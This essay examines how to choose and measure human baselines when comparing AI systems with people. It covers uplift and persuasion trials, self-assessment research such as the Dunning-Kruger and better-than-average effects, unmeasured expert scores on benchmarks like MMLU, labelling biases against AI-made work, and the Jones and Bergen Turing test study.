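One worry about language models is that they could help untrained people make biological weapons. A model's exam results don't settle this, because laboratory work also requires practical skill and a novice without the model can still search the internet.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of novices doing biology laboratory work. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so the models produced no measurable benefit.

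With about 75 people in each group, the two percentages would represent only four and five successes. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models would then run from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't make most novices competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled a small chance of success. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or about people who already have laboratory training.

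A different baseline could have made the same 5.2% look alarming or reassuring. If the other group had had no internet, it would probably have done worse, and the models would have received credit for information anyone can look up. Trained biologists would presumably have done far better than the novices, but that comparison wouldn't have shown whether the models helped.

The internet-only group is the right baseline for measuring what language models add to the resources people had before. A company about to release a new model might instead compare it with models already available. That isolates the effect of the new release, but small effects can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases raises a novice's chance of success by 15% relative to the previous one, the chance roughly quadruples, even though no single release looks dangerous. Regulators should therefore keep a fixed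 baseline, such as novices with only the internet, alongside the comparison with the latest models.

#### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. They tested what AI can do by itself, whereas Hong and colleagues tested what it adds to a person's abilities, so the two studies don't conflict.

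If AI can beat debate champions, we can't judge how persuasive a machine could be by the most persuasive person we have met. Still, debate champions train to win debates, and others, such as experienced fraudsters or preachers, may be better at changing a stranger's mind.

A charity would learn more from a comparison with the canvassers, because it already pays people to do that work. It would also need to know what each donation costs to raise, and whether donors react differently once they know they are talking to a machine.

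Neither baseline is enough for someone worried about political manipulation. A campaign already has advertisements, mailing lists and volunteers, so the effect of AI is what it adds to them. The number of conversations also matters. If a canvasser talks to 50 people a day and changes one mind in 50, a machine half as persuasive that talks to a million people changes 10,000 minds. A test of persuasiveness per conversation would still rank the machine below the canvasser.

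### Which baseline suits which decision

| Decision | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Whether to give workers an AI tool | The same kind of workers with their present tools |
| Whether to replace workers with AI | Those workers with the best tools they could have, including AI |
| Whether to release a model that criminals could misuse | Likely offenders with everything they can already get, and a fixed earlier baseline |
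| Whether to try AI on a problem nobody has solved | The best specialists or teams, with plenty of time |
| Whether someone can supervise an AI system | The people who would do the supervising |
| Whether a system is safe enough for a dangerous job | A maximum acceptable error rate, as well as current human performance |

The first two rows can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose professionals score 75% on the invented test working alone and 85% with AI, while an improved AI system scores 80% alone. The employer should give the professionals the system if five or ten extra points are worth its price. Replacing them with the system could be cheaper, and would raise the score from 75% to 80% if they now work without AI, but it would give up the five points they add to the system's work.

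A machine's work becomes difficult to check once the machine outperforms its supervisor, which can happen before it outperforms the best professional. If the supervisor would score 65% on the invented test, the original machine's 70% may already be a problem, even though most professionals would do better. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the supervisor may still catch many mistakes, but only a test of supervisors would show how many.

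Human performance can be too low or too high a standard for a dangerous job. If surgeons make a fatal mistake once in 1,000 operations and a machine makes one in 2,000, the machine is safer but may still be too dangerous for an operation that patients don't need. Where there is no surgeon, a machine that is worse than one could still be worth using for an operation that saves most patients who would otherwise die.

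## How well people judge human ability, their own included

People's estimates of human performance are a poor substitute for a measured baseline. A company that wants to compare its accountants with an AI system might ask the accountants how well they would do, to save the cost of testing them. Researchers building a benchmark might ask a few experts to guess how experts would score.

Estimates of ability can rank people poorly, and they can also be too high or too low on average. Suppose every adult overestimates their score on the invented test by exactly 20 points. The estimates still rank people correctly, as *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* notes about uniform overconfidence, but the average estimate is 75% when the average score is 55%. If people's guesses were instead far too high about as often as far too low, each guess would be a poor guide to that person's score, but the errors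 would largely cancel in an average over thousands of people.

### Self-estimates and intelligence tests

Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, combined 154 correlations from 41 studies, the oldest from 1915. In each study, people estimated their own mental ability, usually by answering a single question, and took a standardised test. The average correlation between their estimates and their scores was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.37). In a larger analysis of 36,833 people, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024) found a correlation of 0.30.

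IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If we know nothing about someone and guess that their IQ is 100, our typical error is therefore 15 points. If we use their self-estimate to improve the guess, the typical error becomes

15 × √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 14.2 points

A good intelligence test has a typical error of about 4.7 points. Testing people removes more than two thirds of the error in estimating their intelligence, compared with about 6% for asking them how intelligent they are.

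This matters when researchers recruit experts by asking people how good they are. Suppose they want the most able tenth of the population, whose average IQ is about 126, and take the tenth with the highest self-estimates. With a correlation of 0.33 between self-estimates and measured IQ, the people they recruit have an average IQ of only about 109. A baseline from this group would be much too low for the label "top 10%".

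The wording of the question makes some difference. Freund and Kasten estimate a correlation of 0.26 when people rate their general intelligence without a comparison group, and about 0.40 when the question names one, such as other students in their year. The evidence for this difference is not very strong, because an overall test across question types narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, people seem to judge their own intelligence better when given a specific comparison group, just as "human level" is easier to judge when someone specifies which humans. People also judge their numerical ability better than their general intelligence. Even a correlation of 0.56, roughly what Freund and Kasten's estimates imply for numerical ability with a named group, leaves a typical error of more than 12 IQ points.

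### Most people think they are above average

People's errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging over many people doesn't fully cancel them. If the errors did cancel, the average could still be accurate despite a weak correlation.

Heck, Simons and Chabris (2018), in *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, asked 1,838 Americans by telephone in 2009 and 983 online in 2011 whether they agreed with the statement "I am more intelligent than the average person". They weighted both samples to match the population by sex, age and race. Overall, 65% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest didn't know. Neither sample was ideal, because only 2.3% of the telephone calls produced a complete response and the online participants were crowd workers. But the two surveys produced almost the same result, which makes it less likely that either method caused it.

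Most people can be right to think they are above average, if "average" means the mean. If nine out of ten adults score 60% on the invented test and the other scores 10%, the mean is 55% and nine of them are above it. No more than half can be above the median, though. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so their mean and median are the same, and most people can't be above average in intelligence as IQ tests measure it.

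Another excuse is that people understood the question differently. Someone who is good with words and someone who is good with machines could each be right about the kind of intelligence they had in mind. "Average" is also ambiguous. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median* (Kim, Kwon and Chiu, 2017), people compared themselves with an average person and with people at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles. They often took "average" to mean someone below the median, though their interpretation depended on how hard the ability seemed.

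People's answers in Heck and colleagues' surveys bore some relation to their actual intelligence. Among college graduates, 73% said they were above average, and IQ data suggest that 81% to 84% are. Among people without a degree, 55% said so in the telephone survey and 62% online. The paper compares these figures with an estimate that 47% of people with only a high-school diploma are above average, but people without a degree probably overestimate themselves by more than this comparison suggests. If 36% of adults are graduates and about 82% of those are above average, then only about 32% of everyone else can be, because half of all adults are above average.

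#### Easy abilities and hard ones

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people in a group to rate themselves above the group's average. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) analysed 291 samples from 124 articles, covering 965,307 people. About 95% of those people come from five very large samples, so Zell and colleagues used a method that limits the influence of large studies.

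They measured how many standard deviations the average self-rating was from "average". If ratings follow a bell curve, we can convert this distance into a rough percentage of people who rate themselves above average.

| What people rated | Distance from "average" | Approximate share rating themselves above it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything combined | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
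| Abilities | 0.51 | 70% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

The figures for easy and hard abilities come from only seven samples, in which the same people rated themselves on both. Still, the difference between easy and hard abilities is very large, and most people rated themselves below average on hard ones such as juggling or computer programming.

The overall figure for abilities is less certain than it looks, because journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found the effect. Most of Zell and colleagues' checks suggested that this made little difference, but under their most severe assumption the effect for abilities falls from 0.51 to 0.09, which would mean that only about 54% of people rate themselves above average. That assumption is probably too severe, since 65% of people in the American surveys rated themselves above average in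 intelligence.

Researchers cannot correct a self-estimated baseline by subtracting a fixed amount, because people tend to overestimate themselves on easy abilities and underestimate themselves on hard ones. Applied to hard abilities, a correction based on easy ones would lower estimates that may already be too low.

People can also overestimate their score while underestimating their rank. Suppose the average score on a very hard test is 20%. Someone who would get 20% expects to get 35% and thinks most people get 45%. She overestimates her score by 15 points, yet believes she is below average when she is exactly average. Researchers would think she is overconfident if they asked about her score, but too modest if they asked about her rank.

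### Flattery and ignorance

Some of the better-than-average effect looks like wishful thinking. In one experiment that Zell and colleagues review, people who received negative feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who received none. The effect is also larger for traits people consider important. In another study, researchers gave the "average person" the same ratings that participants had previously given themselves, and participants still rated themselves as better than average. People seem to believe their high self-ratings, since they will bet money on outranking others on an objective test.

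But a wish to feel superior doesn't by itself explain why people rate themselves as worse jugglers than most. The results for hard abilities fit the explanation that people think mostly about themselves and too little about everyone else. Someone who drives without trouble feels like a good driver, forgetting that most others can drive too. The same mistake makes someone who drops every ball feel like a bad juggler, even though nearly everyone else would drop them. Focusing on ourselves may even be reasonable, since we know much more about our own abilities than about other people's.

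People also rate other individuals above average, even strangers picked at random, which a wish to flatter oneself can't easily explain. The tendency to rate oneself above average is also smaller when researchers ask how the average person compares with you instead of how you compare with the average person. Zell and colleagues conclude that both motives and ordinary errors of thinking contribute to this tendency.

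Cultural differences are consistent with a role for motives but don't prove one. In studies that tested both groups, the effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. The two groups didn't differ significantly on traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness, which East Asian cultures tend to value more. People may exaggerate the traits their culture admires, or they may receive more praise for them. Either way, a self-estimated baseline from one country would be a poor guide to another.

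Zell and colleagues report that financial incentives for accuracy did not eliminate people's overestimates of their own performance. We would expect this if people lack the information they need to judge themselves. Payment doesn't give them that information, but a test can.

### Are the least able people the least aware of it?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar and asked them to estimate how they ranked. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter slightly underestimated themselves. This pattern is now called the Dunning-Kruger effect.

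Kruger and Dunning proposed that people often need the same skill to give a right answer and to recognise a wrong one. Someone who has never learned a grammatical rule can't notice when they break it. In a further experiment, low scorers became better at judging how they had done on a logic test after a short lesson in logic, which is some evidence for this explanation.

Critics object that the pattern would appear even if low scorers had as much insight as everyone else. To see why, suppose that everyone's self-estimate follows the same rule, plus some random error:

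self-estimate = 0.385 + 0.3 × ability

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the population average. The 0.3 is roughly the correlation found by Freund and Kasten and by Patzl and colleagues. The 0.385 represents general overconfidence and puts the average person's self-estimate at the 65th percentile.

The bottom quarter's ability is 1.27 standard deviations below the population average, so its typical self-estimate is 0.385 − 0.3 × 1.27, which is almost exactly 0, the 50th percentile. The top quarter's typical self-estimate is 0.385 + 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.77, the 78th percentile.

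| Quarter | Middle of its real range | Typical self-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | about 13th percentile | 50th |
| Second | about 38th | 61st |
| Third | about 63rd | 69th |
| Top | about 88th | 78th |

The bottom quarter overestimates itself by about 37 percentile points and the top quarter underestimates itself by about 10, although nobody in the example is especially blind to their own ability. This is partly regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be closer to average on another that is only weakly related to it. General overconfidence also raises everybody's estimate, which makes the bottom quarter's error larger and the top quarter's smaller. Without it, the bottom quarter would place itself at the 35th percentile and the top quarter at the 65th, and their errors would be equally large.

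The bottom quarter of participants in Kruger and Dunning's study placed themselves above the 50th percentile on average, but a weaker correlation between self-estimates and actual scores could explain that. If the correlation in the example were 0.1, the bottom quarter would place themselves at about the 60th percentile.

A correlation of 0.3 means that nearly everyone has poor insight into their ability, so the example doesn't show that people judge themselves well. The dispute is about whether low scorers have even less insight than other people.

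Luck on the test makes the problem worse. Some people are in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their higher self-estimates may be right. The Psychologist describes this as the objection that the typical study "double-dips" by using the same test result to sort people into groups and to judge their self-estimates. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to sort people and the other half to measure their errors. According to Freund and Kasten, the difference between low and high scorers didn't completely disappear when Kruger and Dunning corrected for unreliable test scores. But general overconfidence would leave a difference even with a perfect test, as in the example.

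A better test is whether low scorers' self-estimates are more scattered than other people's. If low scorers have less insight, their guesses should be further from what the general rule predicts, in both directions. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, found that people mispredicted their intelligence by the same amount at every level of ability. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), Hiller argues that this result probably comes from how they converted answers on a rating scale into numbers. The conversion assumes that the steps of the scale are equally far apart. If they aren't, it can hide a real difference in scatter. Hiller thinks an ordinary IQ scale would have been more suitable.

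Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran experiments like Dunning and Kruger's with large online samples and compared mathematical models of how people judge their own answers. They concluded that low scorers are somewhat worse at telling whether an answer is right. So regression to the mean and general overconfidence probably produce much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but there may also be a smaller real effect.

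Even that smaller effect may not require low scorers to be unusually bad at noticing their mistakes. The blog Replication Index points out that someone who answers everything correctly has no mistakes to overlook. Suppose two people each fail to notice half of their mistakes on a 20-question test. The one who makes four mistakes overestimates her score by two questions. The one who makes 16 overestimates his by eight, even though he is just as good at noticing a mistake.

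For someone who needs a baseline, it doesn't matter much who is right. Leaving out the least able people wouldn't make the remaining self-estimates accurate, and researchers would have to test people to identify the least able.

### Baselines that nobody measured

Researchers who report a human baseline are often estimating other people's ability instead of their own, and some report no baseline. Of the 451 entries in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers, only 146 (about a third) presented a human baseline. Fewer than 146 may have measured one, because the reviewers asked only whether a paper presented a baseline, and an estimate could qualify.

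When a benchmark has no baseline and someone asks whether a model has reached human level, a guess tends to fill the gap.

The best-known example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. They tested crowd workers without special training, who got 34.5%, where guessing would get 25%. The figure that became famous was an "expert-level" accuracy of about 89.8%, but nobody had tested a group of experts to get it.

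Some of the questions came from real exams. For each exam with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the American medical licensing exam. Where they had no such results, they made what they called an educated guess. They then combined the figures into one estimate and explained their method in the paper.

In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first to outperform human experts on the test. The expert score was 89.8%, but it was partly a guess and much less precise than the decimal place made it look. If the guesses covered half of the questions and were two points too high on average, the true expert score would be 88.8%, and Gemini's lead would be 1.2 points instead of 0.2. If they were two points too low, the experts would still be ahead, with 90.8%.

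The word "expert" was also misleading, because the 95th-percentile medical candidate and the 95th-percentile law candidate are different people. Someone who matched both, and did as well in the other 55 subjects, would be more learned than anyone alive. The 89.8% was therefore probably much too high for any real person, and models may have passed the best individual humans well before December 2023. It may have been about right for a team of specialists, but only a test could show that.

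Humanity's Last Exam is a newer collection of about 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Articles about it often say that human experts score about 90%, but this figure doesn't seem to come from any published test of people. It may come from assuming that experts can answer the questions because experts wrote them. But each author chose something she already knew, and another specialist in the same field may never have worked on that problem.

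GPQA gives reason to think that 90% is too high. PhD holders averaged at most about 70% on it, even with four options to choose from. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam offer no options, and the exam consists of questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. If the real figure for experts were 60%, a model that scored 70% would be ahead of them, but anyone who believed the 90% figure would think it was still far behind. Researchers could measure the real figure by giving a few hundred of the exam's questions to specialists who didn't help write them.

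Assumed baselines aren't always too high. Mercor's accountants scored, on average, between the task writers' forecasts for junior and mid-level accountants. The writers knew the tasks in detail, which probably helped. But their two forecasts were 25 points apart, too wide a range to settle a close comparison.

### Skills that feel effortless

People can also misjudge human ability by failing to notice it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

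Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see, move and grasp things, so natural selection improved these skills over hundreds of millions of years, and most of the work now happens without our awareness. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky similarly wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

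Early AI researchers seem to have made this mistake. Programs could soon prove theorems and solve algebra problems, which educated people found hard, and many researchers expected vision and common sense to follow quickly. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. He may have been too optimistic about machines for other reasons, but he and his colleagues had clearly underestimated how much ability it takes to tell a cup from a chair.

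The paradox is a less reliable guide to which tasks will be difficult for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that it mainly describes which problems AI researchers think are worth working on. Hardly anyone works on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the remaining tasks make the pattern look stronger than it is. Machines have also become much better at recognising objects since 1988. But the paradox can still be right that people overlook their effortless skills, whether or not those skills are difficult for machines.

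Tests can leave out skills that people take for granted. A receptionist asked to describe her job will probably mention the telephone, the calendar and the booking system. She is less likely to mention that she recognises regular visitors, hears when someone is upset and can find a dropped key under a chair. A benchmark based on her list would leave out much of what she does best. If a machine matched her score, its makers might conclude that it could do her job.

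Her mistake is to underestimate how much skill the task requires, and vanity is not the cause. She may also overestimate how she ranks among people, since most people overrate themselves on easy abilities, and a survey might well find her calling herself better than average at recognising faces. Asking her to be more modest would correct only her estimate of her rank. To find the skill she overlooks, researchers would have to watch her work and write down everything she does, including what she would never think to mention.

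## Biases in favour of humans and in favour of machines

Many misjudgements favour either people or machines because of what people want or expect. Someone can also misjudge without taking sides, for example by overlooking her own skills.

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) answered several objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this superiority to be necessary, because then humans couldn't lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly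 than others do. He didn't think the argument needed refuting, and suggested that people who felt this way seek consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right that there is little to refute. If thinking machines would be dreadful, that is a reason not to build them, but it doesn't make them less possible. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse, reasoning that thinking machines would cure diseases and so must be on their way. But he gave no evidence of how common the fear was, and someone who dreads thinking machines may still have a good argument that a particular machine doesn't think.

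### Changing the definition after a machine succeeds

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do something makes the ability less impressive. Critics said that a machine would never, for example, have a sense of humour or learn from experience. When someone described a method by which it might, the critics tended to find the method "rather base".

This is close to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. After IBM's program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had used brute force instead of understanding. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" for AI researchers, in which other fields absorb their successes and leave them with the unsolved problems.

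The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a related reaction. They divided human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think only humans have, such as humour, beliefs and a personality. In their main experiment, as described by Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. The whole series of studies had 5,111 participants, and in one study a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

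These results support the AI effect less than they seem to. If people stopped valuing an ability once machines had it, the ratings for logic and language should have fallen, but they didn't. In addition, the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can believe without contradiction that a machine reasons well and that friendship matters more to being human than reasoning does.

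The higher ratings could reflect the comparison people were given rather than a wish to protect human status. Someone who has just read about France, for example, will probably describe what is special about Italy differently from someone who has just read about Japan. Santoro and Monin also ran the experiments before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users would react the same way.

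#### When a new criterion is fair

Revising a criterion can be the right response to a machine's success. Many people once thought that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence. Deep Blue played at that level but couldn't hold a conversation or learn another game. Those people had to either credit Deep Blue with general intelligence or conclude that chess didn't require it, and the second was plainly more sensible.

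To tell whether a critic has learned something or is evading defeat, we can ask whether he stated the new criterion before the machine succeeded and whether it applies to people too. Suppose a critic of Deep Blue says that an intelligent player should be able to learn a new board game from its rules. Most people can do this, so the criterion doesn't hold machines to a higher standard, and if he had already stated it in 1990, he didn't invent it to avoid defeat. If he says instead that an intelligent player never makes an absurd blunder, he would have to say that chess champions aren't intelligent either, because they sometimes make one.

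Neither check is conclusive. People may see what is wrong with a criterion only when a machine meets it, as happened with chess, so a late revision can still be right. A critic who revises late can compensate by saying now what would change his mind and then keeping to it. ARC Prize did something similar by releasing each of its newer tests while machines still scored close to zero. A criterion that applies to people can also be unfair. For example, everybody meets the requirement that a chess player be made of living cells, but the critic would have to explain why cells matter in chess.

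How often a critic has revised his criteria for intelligence also matters. A critic who gives up chess as a criterion may have learned something about chess, but if he has also given up Go, recognising photographs and passing exams, he has learned that he is bad at choosing criteria and should have less confidence in the next one.

Enthusiasts should face the same checks. If someone predicted that a system would replace radiologists and now cites its exam results as evidence of success, she has also changed the criterion.

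### Judging machines by an inflated picture of people

A critic can keep the criterion fixed and still favour humans by exaggerating how well people meet it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, who first wrote about this mistake in comparisons between people and animals, calls it anthropofabulation. For example, a critic might conclude that a language model can't reason because it gave a plausible but false explanation of how it reached an answer. But people also give false explanations of their own choices, often sincerely, so by the same standard they can't reason either.

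Measuring people on the same task can correct an exaggerated view of human ability. Someone who reads that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games may imagine that an ordinary person would solve nearly all of them, but players finished the public games in only 42% of attempts. If measurement shows that people do as well as a critic supposed, the critic hasn't exaggerated, and the machine's failure counts against it.

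"Auxiliary oversight" is one of two other ways of favouring humans that Millière and Rathkopf describe. It means treating every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, without considering other causes. In one of their examples, a model reads that someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and it must decide whether that was the glow sticks or the jars. The model preferred "jars" when researchers allowed it only a few steps of internal computation, but "glow sticks" when they allowed it more.

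One correct answer to a question with two options proves little, since guessing would be right half the time. But the model's results on reasoning tests also improved when it had more steps. It resembles a student who can't do a calculation in her head but can do it on paper. Whether the failure matters depends on the use. Someone who needs an instant answer can't give the model more steps, and should count the mistakes it makes without them.

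"Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a success because the machine achieved it in a different way from people. Suppose a network learns a method of addition that works for any two numbers but isn't the one children learn at school. Millière and Rathkopf say that it can add. A network that had only memorised a huge table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. They accept that human thinking is a natural starting point for finding abilities in machines, since it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, but they don't require machines to think the same way.

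A machine's method is relevant when it helps to predict failures on new cases. A critic who says that Deep Blue merely searches through moves gives a good reason to doubt that it could advise a government, but not that it plays chess well.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers often warn against inferring competence from a good performance but rarely warn against inferring incompetence from a bad one. They suspect this imbalance comes from a reasonable desire to counter exaggerated claims about machines. If they are right, many people who judge machines too harshly are overcorrecting for other people's exaggerations, not trying to feel superior.

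### The same work with a different label

Researchers can measure one bias in favour of humans quite directly, by changing only who people think made something. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

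| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when there were no labels, but this preference disappeared when the passages were correctly labelled. Haverals and Martin put the bias among people at 13.7 percentage points, the difference between swapped and correct labels. That figure combines GPT-4's gain from swapped labels with its loss from correct ones. Preference for GPT-4 was 7.5 points lower with correct labels than with no labels, which is the better measure of how much a machine loses when people know what it is.

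One label named Queneau and his translator, and the other named GPT-4. Some participants may have preferred the work of a published author, which would be reasonable because the styles were his. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on language models, which showed a similar bias. We therefore don't know how much of the effect among people came from Queneau's name.

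Surprisingly, the language models' bias towards human work was two and a half times as large as people's. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed it from human writing and from the human preferences used in their training. A model presumably has no pride to protect, so learned associations alone can produce a preference for human work. This makes it harder to attribute people's preference to wishful thinking. The bias is also a practical problem, because developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and a grader that sees the labels may mark the machine's work down.

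#### Paintings and prices

Experiments with pictures have given similar results. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, randomly labelled half as human-made and half as AI-made. They gave lower ratings to the images labelled as AI-made, although more than 70% said they couldn't have told the difference without the labels. The average gap between a participant's ratings for the two labels was 0.51 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about seven in ten participants favoured the images labelled as human-made.

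Part of the AI label's effect is reasonable. The label had its largest effect, 0.57, on how expensive the images seemed. An original painting costs more than a perfect copy because buyers care who made it, and they may care in the same way whether an AI made it. Participants in a later experiment also sensibly guessed that paintings with the AI label had taken less time to produce.

But people also rated the images labelled as AI-made as less bright, by 0.21. A label can't change how bright a picture is, so this difference must be an error. When separate groups saw different labels, so that nobody compared the two directly, the differences in price and skill remained but those in qualities such as colourfulness did not. The label seems to distort what people think they see mainly when they look at human and AI work side by side.

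*Humans versus AI* describes an experiment in which people saw two abstract paintings, both by humans, with one randomly labelled human-made and the other AI-made. They tended to prefer the one labelled human-made. In another study, people judged AI art less harshly after watching videos of robots making it, perhaps because they could see some effort.

PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* reports that the effect of labels is larger among people who believe more strongly that creativity is human. We would expect this if people were defending humanity, but also if they sincerely believed that machines can't be creative and used the label as evidence.

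#### How large is the penalty for writing?

Early evidence about writing was mixed. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that telling readers AI was involved had no meaningful effect on their ratings of short stories. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covered 16 experiments with 27,491 people and found that readers rate creative writing lower when they think an AI model wrote it or helped. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, puts the average reduction at 6.2%, which would lower a rating of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

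In these experiments ChatGPT wrote all the text, whatever the label said, so differences in quality can't explain the result. The penalty varied with the material. In one experiment it was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, at least in ratings of creativity and enjoyment. A researcher who corrected every judgement of AI writing by a fixed 6.2% would therefore sometimes overcorrect. Hiding the labels is simpler and doesn't require knowing the size of the penalty.

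### Seeing a person in a chatbot

People can also credit a machine with qualities it doesn't have. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what someone typed and turned them into replies, often the kind of question a therapist might ask. It didn't understand the conversation, but people attributed human qualities to it. The tendency to do this with simple programs is called the ELIZA effect.

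People don't necessarily attribute much to machines when asked directly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI systems and other things. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in the ability to plan and act, which is, if anything, too low for systems that can work through a complicated task. They attributed more moral responsibility to AI, and held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

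This is good evidence that people in general don't believe chatbots have rich inner lives. It doesn't rule out the ELIZA effect, because people may treat a chatbot as a person during a conversation but deny in a survey that it has feelings.

Experts can also anthropomorphise language models. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of papers and found that human-like terms are common and increasing in research on language models. They argue that such terms can lead researchers to assume, for example, that a model has to reason in ordinary language or that tests made for people are the right ones for it. The words alone are weak evidence of what researchers believe, though, since astronomers still say "sunrise" while knowing that the Earth turns.

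### A model that people thought was more human than people

The ELIZA effect raises a doubt about the Turing test, because people who can see a mind in ELIZA may be poor judges. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, included ELIZA in their experiment partly for this reason. They recruited 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers instructed some of the language models to adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and answered in a few words.

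| System | How often interrogators thought it was the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

If interrogators had guessed at random, they would have picked each system as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, and so more often than the real people it was competing against.

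Only part of ELIZA's 23% is the ELIZA effect as people usually understand it. Some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but many of those who chose ELIZA explained that it didn't behave like an AI. One thought that an AI wouldn't be so rude. By 2025, people expected chatbots to be helpful and polite, so a crude program could pass for a person because it was unhelpful and rude.

The figures also show that Turing's original target was easy. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so the model met the target. They were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, a 1960s program, which missed the target by only seven points.

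#### What beating the human baseline shows

On most tests, a machine that outscores people has done the task better, but the task here is to seem human. The real people were human by definition, so GPT-4.5 outscored them by coming closer to the interrogators' idea of how a person chats. If interrogators expect people to make typing mistakes and give short answers, a machine that always does so will be judged human more often than people who do so only sometimes.

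The human baseline also depends on the opponent, because each game has one winner and one loser. The same group of people won 77% of their games against ELIZA and 27% against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so neither figure is a general measure of how human people seem.

The models were also better prepared than the people. Jones and Bergen tested five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, then chose the combination of persona and two main models that did best. The human participants were whoever signed up, and they received no coaching. To make the test fairer, researchers could have volunteers try several ways of answering, then select those who seemed most human for the final test. People might then win more often against the same models.

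Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games, and relied more on small talk and questions about feelings. Not knowing something was a fairly reliable sign that a witness was human, so a machine can fail because it answers every question perfectly.

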